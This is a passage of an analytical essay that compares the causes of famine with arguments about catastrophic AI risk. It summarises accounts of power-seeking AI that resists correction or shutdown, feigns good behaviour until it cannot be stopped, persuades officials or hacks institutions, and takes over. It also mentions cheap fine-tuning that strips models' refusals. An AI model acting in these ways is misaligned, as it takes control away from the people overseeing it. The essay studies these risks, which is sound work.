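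The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that great famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, even though the world's population was much larger. Most of this decline came from famines killing fewer people, as the number of new famines fell only from about five a decade before 1950 to four a decade afterwards.

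Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) credits the decline in famine deaths partly to higher crop yields, more food per person, cheaper food, better health care, less extreme poverty, fewer wars and more democracy. Similar weather struck northern China in the 1870s and again in the 1920s, but the death toll fell from between 9 and 13 million to about half a million, partly because better transport allowed quick relief. But better transport saves few people if nobody can or will use it to deliver food. By Bell and de Waal's count, another famine in northern China killed ten million people in 1928–30. Drought and locusts triggered it, and an economic crisis and fighting between warlords made it worse.

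Rising income seems to have almost completely ended famines triggered by natural causes. All 16 of them struck countries with an income per head below about $1,100 a year, in 2011 dollars. De Waal and Bell conclude that countries above this line are no longer vulnerable to great famines caused by bad weather or economic shocks alone. Almost every country is now above it, with exceptions including Somalia (about $650), Yemen ($350) and South Sudan ($250).

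Income per head is an aggregate variable, and it is useful here. But sixteen famines are too few to fix the threshold exactly. Richer countries also tend to have better roads, clinics and governments, and any of these might be what protects people. Being above the threshold does not guarantee protection from famine caused by a siege or a hostile government. War can also push a country back below it, as de Waal and Bell say happened in Syria and Yemen.

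Global averages have been a less useful guide to recent famines. The UN estimated that the share of the world's people who were hungry fell from 8.7 per cent in 2022 to 8.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.2 per cent in 2024, but famines became more numerous over the same period (de Waal, 2025, *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous*). The increase follows an unusually quiet period in the early 2000s, and death tolls remain far below those of the mid-twentieth century.

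Scores for individual countries match famines somewhat better. The countries that suffered famine all scored low on one leading index of food security, but Burundi, usually the lowest, did not have a crisis serious enough for the international famine review committee to examine. Sudan and Ethiopia had such crises, although neither ranked among the worst for the availability or affordability of food. De Waal thinks this mismatch between averages and famines is consistent with people using hunger as a weapon.

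Two famines were under way in 2025, one in Sudan and one in Gaza. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) classifies famines by current hunger, malnutrition and death rates, so it can identify one long before 100,000 people have died. *Famine in Sudan, Famine in Gaza* (de Waal and Bell, 2025) reports that Sudan had declined slowly, with famine conditions in parts of the country from April 2024, while Gaza declined very sharply. Save the Children's *Famine Myths vs Facts* reports that more than half a million people in Gaza faced catastrophic hunger, the IPC's worst category, when the IPC confirmed famine in and around Gaza City.

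In November 2026, two UN agencies warned that hunger would worsen in 16 places over the next six months, up from 13 in their June report. Schoenthaler (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, that violence was driving hunger in 12 of them. Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen faced the gravest threats.

Weather and food supply still matter in these places. AllAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026) describes a drought across roughly half of Sudan that has reduced food supplies and raised prices in a country already at war. In Somalia, which is below the income threshold, the IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* warns of famine as floods add to existing hunger. Both reports warn of risk rather than announce new famines.

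Governments and aid agencies may also find the next famine harder to detect. Aid to the five countries most at risk fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, and an FAO official told Schoenthaler that the cuts were undermining the collection of data on hunger.

### The press and the vote

In 1999, Sen wrote that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". The book chapter *Democracies and Famines* sets out his reasoning. A free press warns people that a famine is coming, opposition politicians attack the government for doing nothing, and voters can remove that government. The argument depends on both information and punishment. Mao's colleagues heard at least one warning in 1959, but neither voters nor newspapers could punish them for ignoring it.

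The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression. The deadliest famines, including those in China and North Korea, mostly struck where the score was very low. In India, famines became rarer and smaller after independence in 1947, when freedom of expression greatly improved. Very few famines have struck countries that scored above their regional average.

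The foundation considers Sen's hypothesis confirmed, but a chart like this can't separate the effect of a free press from the effects of other differences between countries. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, and wealth and peace both help prevent famine. Famine may also sometimes lead to censorship, because governments that starve people have good reason to silence reporters. In almost every country with a recent famine or a serious threat of one, the authorities have obstructed or manipulated the collection of data on hunger.

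The exceptions include the famines in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi and Niger, and in southern Sudan in 1988. The World Peace Foundation suggests that the freer countries' famines were mostly smaller, that some governments lacked the means to act, and that some victims belonged to groups with little political influence. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the exceptions were known, and it can be hard to choose between them. For Malawi, the foundation cites research that the government had almost no room for manoeuvre, while Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* blames officials who hoarded grain until ordinary people couldn't afford it.

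Bihar is a difficult case partly because nobody knows how many people died. Death records imply 50,000 to 175,000 more deaths than usual, according to *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007). The top of that range would make it a great famine, but some demographers consider the records too poor to support any estimate.

The two political scientists argue that even an elected government can gain by letting people starve. Relief costs money or raises food prices for others, so it loses votes as well as winning some. Suppose a famine threatens 3 per cent of voters, and the government would lose all of them if it did nothing. If relief would turn 5 per cent of voters elsewhere against it, the government would lose fewer votes by doing nothing. If the famine threatened 30 per cent of voters, it would clearly lose fewer by providing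 relief. A government fighting a civil war may even gain support by letting people on the other side go hungry.

On this theory, dictators face a similar choice but have fewer people to please, so they can protect the members of the elite whom a famine harms and leave everyone else to starve. North Korea diverted food aid to officials and soldiers in the 1990s and cut off regions that mattered little to the regime's survival. An elected government that decides to act has too many supporters to help individually, so it is more likely to provide relief to everyone affected. Foreign aid makes it cheaper for both kinds of government to act.

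Plümper and Neumayer tested the theory on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. They found, as they had predicted, that famine deaths could occur in democracies but were likely to be lower than in autocracies. Jonas Gamso studied 110 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that democracies coped better with sudden drops in food aid. His finding is relevant to the current cuts, although he measured food insecurity rather than famine.

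Elections also do little to protect people from a government they can't vote out. The World Peace Foundation counts Gaza among the famines that strike a targeted group under a relatively free government, in this case Israel's. Gaza's residents have no vote in Israeli elections. De Waal argued in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000) that democratic institutions prevent famine only when political coalitions use them for that purpose, creating what he calls an "anti-famine political contract".

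In Bihar, that contract was weak and slow to take effect. The same party governed the state and the country, yet the central government at first refused to help because it thought the state government incompetent. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, which it lost, and its successor declared one. Most of the grain that reached Bihar came from the United States.

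## The case that capability growth drives the risk

People who hold the capability-growth explanation think AI could cause a catastrophe even under institutions good enough to prevent most famines. Some expect capable AI systems with the wrong goals to take power from people. Others worry that AI will make mass killing so cheap and easy that somebody will eventually do it. AI systems now do AI research, which could make capability grow faster and faster and bring either disaster closer.

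### AI systems that seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument about losing control into steps. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to predict what would happen if they gained more computing power or if people tried to turn them off. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, makes plans but doesn't qualify because its model of the world covers only the board.

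Such a system might seek power even if nobody designed it to, because power helps with almost any objective. An AI system told to raise a company's profits, for example, can't do that if someone turns it off, and it could do more with extra money and computers. If its objective differs from what people really want, it also has a reason to resist correction.

The full argument has six steps. Carlsmith estimated how likely each was to come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had.

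| Step | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
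| The loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The estimates multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

Only the first step is directly about capability growth, and making it certain would raise the total probability only from 5 to about 8 per cent. But capability also affects the later steps, because a more capable system would be harder to contain. Institutions affect them too, since competition between companies strengthens the incentives, and companies decide which systems to release. Capability would be the main driver only if the later steps remained likely even with responsible companies and competent governments.

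Carlsmith thinks power-seeking is the most plausible way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe, because people would then face an opponent. Contamination from a nuclear accident, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power could still do great harm, but only with the power it already had, and it wouldn't resist attempts to stop it.

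Carlsmith is less convinced by the popular analogy that humans should fear smarter machines because the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans can also influence how AI systems turn out, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. Carlsmith accepts that companies may not need APS systems if specialised ones that don't plan can do most of the work, but he still expects pressure to build them, because planning is useful for many tasks and the most efficient ways of developing AI may produce it.

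Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more confident. Their book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In a passage quoted by the legal website Lawfare, they write that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

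Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers, and an automatic training process adjusts them until the system performs well. The engineers don't write the system's goals and can't reliably read them from the numbers, so a system may behave well in training while pursuing goals they didn't intend. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any goals that arise this way would be easier to satisfy in a world without humans, and that a superintelligence could bring about such a world.

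Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes that somebody builds the system, so it skips Carlsmith's first two steps. Carlsmith's other four estimates multiply to about 10 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe. The comparison is rough, because an APS system can be much weaker than a superintelligence. The book gives good reason to think that a system's goals could differ from the intended ones, but less reason to think that nearly every such difference would be fatal, which it must show to justify the confidence of its title.

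### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists couldn't have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, so sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

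The argument rests almost entirely on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. If 1,000 randomly chosen people have the means, the chance that at least one would do it is about 0.01 per cent. If 100 million do, the chance is over 99.99 per cent, even though nobody has become more violent.

The danger also depends on how much harm each attack does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions with a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

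Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people.

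Supporters of the institutional explanation could claim the hypothesis as their own, since it mentions institutions. But ordinary good government would not be enough to prevent the disaster, because stopping every attacker might require real-time surveillance of the whole population. Even institutions that most people would now call sound might leave the harm from highly capable systems close to 95, instead of 5, in the earlier table of invented scores.

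Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, because a single black ball would be enough and might arrive without any earlier trend.

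Physicist Michael Nielsen applies the hypothesis to AI and argues that *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would not remove the danger. A system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases also has a lot of knowledge about how to cause them. One company can train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but others may set looser limits. Removing the limits can also be cheap. Nielsen cites biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

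Nielsen's example of a possible user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, but its attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. Nielsen fears that AI could supply the competence such groups have lacked.

Nielsen thinks alignment research could make things worse, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up capability growth. One reply is that well-aligned AI could refuse to develop any technology that institutions can't handle, but this works only if nearly every capable system has the same limits. Another is that AI would also help defenders. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they appeared, but he doubts they could keep up if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly.

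### AI that does AI research

If AI systems did most AI research, each improvement would speed up work on the next. Tom Davidson and co-authors at the research organisation Forethought have studied whether progress would then keep accelerating or slow down as the easy discoveries ran out.

The answer depends largely on a number called *r*, which measures the returns to research. It is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software that is twice as good might do twice as much useful work on the same chips. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the software's quality takes four times as much research.

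Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the software doubles in quality, research then goes twice as fast. In symbols, let A be the quality of the software and R the total research so far, both starting at 1:

A = R^r

To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), but they work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The doublings come at a steady pace when r is 1, speed up when r is above 1, and slow down when r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

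| Months taken | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third doubling | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth doubling | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth doubling | 192 | 12 | 3 |

All five doublings take 31 years when r is 0.5, but less than three years when r is 2.

The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because the formula would then give infinite progress in a finite time. It would fall as the software approached the best that the chips could run. Research may also have to wait for experiments or human decisions, in which case doubling the quality of the software would not double the pace of research. An r above 1 today would therefore mean a temporary acceleration, but it could still be very large, since ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better.

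The feedback may already have begun. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

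This doesn't show that r is above 1. Even with an r of 0.5, AI could double the pace of research once, but each later doubling would take longer than the last. METR also reported no strong diminishing returns, which is more relevant, but outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

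### Measuring the trend

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, regardless of how long the AI system takes. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

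METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If this continued for another two to four years, AI systems would be able to do many week-long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November 2026, 20 months after METR's forecast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

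AI systems have improved quickly at paid work too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI systems real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

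The rise in the time horizon is much more certain than its exact value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) noted that the test had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but has to estimate how long people would take to do them.

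Multiplying the horizon by the same amount can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the early growth, but not the recent growth, which came on longer tasks.

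Progress is less impressive on work that requires judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). If AI systems can't choose good research directions, people will have to keep choosing them, which could limit the feedback that Davidson describes.

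Each danger also needs a different measure of capability. One system might be enough for a takeover, so the capability of the best model matters, even if a company uses that model only internally and hasn't released it. For the spread of dangerous knowledge, the best model that anyone can use without restrictions matters more. If a single system can cause the disaster, a maximum avoids the problem with averages such as food per head, which can hide the people who have nothing.

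### Safeguards that depend on capability

AI developers have built the same reasoning into their safety rules. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. Under these frameworks, the developer lists dangerous abilities in advance, such as seriously helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. A model that reaches a *capability threshold* needs stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft or filters that block dangerous answers.

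The thresholds describe what a model can do, but the company still has to decide whether the model has reached one and how to respond. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as saying Anthropic appears to have crossed it already.

### From a trend to a catastrophe

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart of growing AI capability doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more capable AI does not simply mean greater danger. They list other conditions for an AI system to cause an existential catastrophe on its own, including autonomy, access to the outside world, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They add that even a civilisation-scale disaster would not be existential if the survivors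 could recover.

The trend in capabilities alone does not show how AI would cause harm, but the capability-growth explanation also includes specific paths to it. Carlsmith's six steps lead to a permanent loss of control, and Bostrom's argument leads to mass death. Capability growth would explain why these paths are opening now, even if laws and human motives have barely changed. It also makes some of the other conditions for these paths more likely. Strategic competence is a capability, and a system that can do a week's work without help is more useful with autonomy and access, so companies will be tempted to grant both.

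Capability growth creates pressure to give AI systems more freedom, but people can still refuse. The capability-growth explanation therefore also needs reasons to think that even good institutions would fail to resist this pressure or to control the results.

### Why better institutions might not be enough

One reason is that capabilities can grow faster than governments can regulate them. If a government took three years to pass and enforce a law, and the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double ten times before the law took effect. It would grow about a thousandfold, from a week of human work to roughly twenty years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even a few doublings could make a rule out of date.

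Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They warn that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. They also warn that there is no agreed scale for measuring either capability or control.

Institutions also tend to learn from their mistakes. China's leaders dismissed a warning of famine in 1959, but in 1961 they could still send grain to the villages. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that the first attempt to align a superintelligence has to succeed, and that tests on weaker systems can't guarantee this. Their argument is weaker if smaller failures come first and are similar enough to the large one for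 people to learn from them. But an AI system that can plan might foresee that people would retrain it after any misbehaviour, and behave well until they could no longer stop it.

A power-seeking AI system might also weaken the institutions that are supposed to control it. Unlike a drought, it could persuade officials, break into their computers or make companies depend on it. Capability and institutions were separate in the earlier table of invented scores, but here a rise in capability would itself make sound institutions fail. Capability growth could then be the main driver of the risk even if institutions had failed in every catastrophe.

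This argument applies much less to human misuse. Someone who uses an AI model to design a virus may still have to buy DNA, and Bostrom suggests allowing only a few closely monitored companies to make it.

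## The case that institutional failure drives the risk

Some people who attribute the risk to institutional failure fear that AI will weaken institutions until they collapse. Others think ordinary regulation could prevent a catastrophe if governments made the effort.

### Harm that nobody intends

Discussions of AI risk used to divide most harms into misuse, where somebody uses AI maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and circumstances behind people's earlier decisions.

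One historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to millions of deaths while working as intended.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Better data analysis might let one country track another's submarines and missiles closely enough to destroy them. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI could make nuclear war more likely in this way even if it controlled no weapons.

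Existing pressures can also make AI systems more dangerous. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, the car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars when they wanted to impress a new chief executive.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how much the risk would fall if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would fall a lot, misuse or accident may be enough to explain it, but if it would hardly change, the cause is probably structural. They compare structural cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

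The Uber crash shows how hard this test is to apply. One engineer who insisted on keeping automatic braking enabled might have prevented the crash, but another engineer under the same pressure might have disabled it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* is sympathetic to the idea but acknowledges that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

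Calling a risk "structural" can also excuse people, even when the explanation attributes the risk to a lack of accountability. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah commented that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### A race between two developers

Competition is the simplest example of a structural risk. Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI systems, and each can either test its system fully or cut testing to release it sooner. The market is worth 100 (all the numbers here are invented). The companies split it equally if they make the same choice, but if only one cuts testing, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that cuts testing also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost (the cost multiplied by its probability) of 20 to each company.

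| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A cuts testing** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B tests fully, A gets 60 by cutting testing and 50 by testing. If B cuts testing, A gets 10 by doing the same and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by cutting testing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut testing and get 10, although each would have got 50 if both had tested fully. This happens even though both companies understand the risk perfectly and neither wants a disaster.

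A regulator could end this race by fining any company that cuts testing. With a fine of 15, a company that cut testing would earn 45 against a careful competitor and lose 5 against a careless one, so both companies would do better to test. Both should welcome the rule, because each would earn 50 and neither would pay the fine. The AI systems are equally capable with or without the rule, so in this example the difference in outcome is due entirely to the institution.

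The race also depends on who bears the losses from a disaster. Cutting testing gains a company 30 in sales, whatever its competitor does. If the company's expected loss from cutting testing were more than 30 instead of 20, it would choose to test even without a fine. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss could stay below 30 even if the harm to everyone else was enormous.

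Capability growth could make the race harder to stop. If better AI doubled the value of the market and the companies' shares of it stayed the same, a company would gain 60 by cutting testing, and a fine of 15 would no longer be enough to deter it.

A company that always tested would halve the number of dangerous releases if there were only two companies, but it would make much less difference if there were twenty, especially if its customers moved to its competitors. The example therefore fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test better as the number of competitors grows.

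No regulator has this kind of authority over rival countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Even if every government reasoned this way, they could all end up with weapons none of them trusts. Countries have sometimes escaped such traps through treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

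### Normal accidents

Some systems may be dangerous even without competition. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is *complex interaction*, where parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, where each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to stop and think.

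A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to fix a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

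Perrow thought safety devices could make a system less safe, because each one adds complexity. He also saw a conflict in managing complex, tightly coupled systems, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises but tight coupling requires them to follow central rules exactly. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His theory is awkward for anyone who hopes better institutions can make every technology safe, because he explained accidents by how people organise a system but still recommended not building some systems at all.

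Modern AI has both of Perrow's properties in some uses. Engineers can't fully predict how a trained model will behave, and companies can connect many models to each other and let them act faster than people can follow. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that highly capable AI would remove delays and other frictions that have given human institutions a margin of error. In Perrow's terms, AI would make society more tightly coupled. The paper calls the danger structural, but it would grow with capability, since a weak system couldn't remove much friction.

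### Many small disruptions

Perrow mostly studied single plants, ships and aircraft, but whole societies can fail in a similar way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* route, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

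The accumulative route begins with local harm, such as a cyberattack, a wave of false information or a fault in an automated trading system. The effects spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and then reinforce each other. For example, a government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which would provoke more resistance and then more surveillance. Eventually society reaches a threshold beyond which even a modest shock makes it collapse.

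An invented example shows how a modest shock can cause a collapse. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100. Each year, AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 15, and institutions restore 5. After seven years, it has fallen to 30. A shock of 40, which would have been harmless at the start, now causes a collapse. If institutions had restored 15 a year, the capacity would still be 100.

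The outcome therefore depends on how much damage occurs and how much of it is repaired. More capable AI could increase the damage, and failing institutions would repair less of it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story set in 2040. AI has already made markets unstable, eliminated many jobs and filled the media with convincing fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust what they read or see can't agree on how to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

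One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections can also bring help, as better transport did when drought struck northern China in the 1920s. The argument is more convincing about how millions of people might die than about why humanity would never recover.

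### A world of many powers

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, asks what could happen if three assumptions hold:

- Many governments, companies and other human organisations share power, and none can ignore the united opposition of the rest.
- Change is fast, but slow enough for people to keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
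- No AI agent has unlimited ambitions, like the imaginary system that takes over the world to make paperclips.

These assumptions rule out a sudden AI takeover at the start. Bales argues that AI could still cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition is broader than a permanent loss of human control, because it includes a permanent dictatorship run by humans.

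The argument consists of three claims. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of biological weapons. Together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, like the two causes in the earlier table of invented scores. The total damage will be large enough to cause a catastrophe or be one.

Bales expects the harms to interact because each can weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. Lost jobs and growing inequality can lead to political conflict. Rich people have the most power to prevent the harm, but they may do little about problems they can largely avoid by paying for private hospitals and gated communities.

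The resulting crisis could lead to catastrophe in several ways. A few people or countries might gain so much power that nobody could take it back. Organisations might also hand one decision after another to AI systems to avoid falling behind, until no human was in control.

Bales also thinks that a divided and exhausted society would be easier for power-seeking AI systems to take over, especially if people had already put them in charge of important decisions. An AI system too weak to defeat today's institutions might succeed against failing ones. Rising capability could make institutions fail, as the previous section described, but institutional failure can also reduce the capability a takeover requires.

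Bales considers the model plausible enough to investigate but doesn't claim that this outcome is likely. To explore what could go wrong, he mostly sets aside ways AI might help, such as by strengthening computer security. He also assumes that AI will rapidly become more capable and match or exceed people at many tasks. His model therefore shows how catastrophe might happen without a superintelligent enemy, but it still depends on capability growth.

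### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on institutions, but they are much more optimistic. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people need time to turn new methods into products and then to reorganise their work around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories had to change their layout and working practices to benefit from it.

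Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Such failures give organisations good reason to be careful. But hospitals were using the tool when it failed, so the example also shows that organisations can adopt a dangerous system too early.

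They also distinguish having access to AI from using it heavily. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old.

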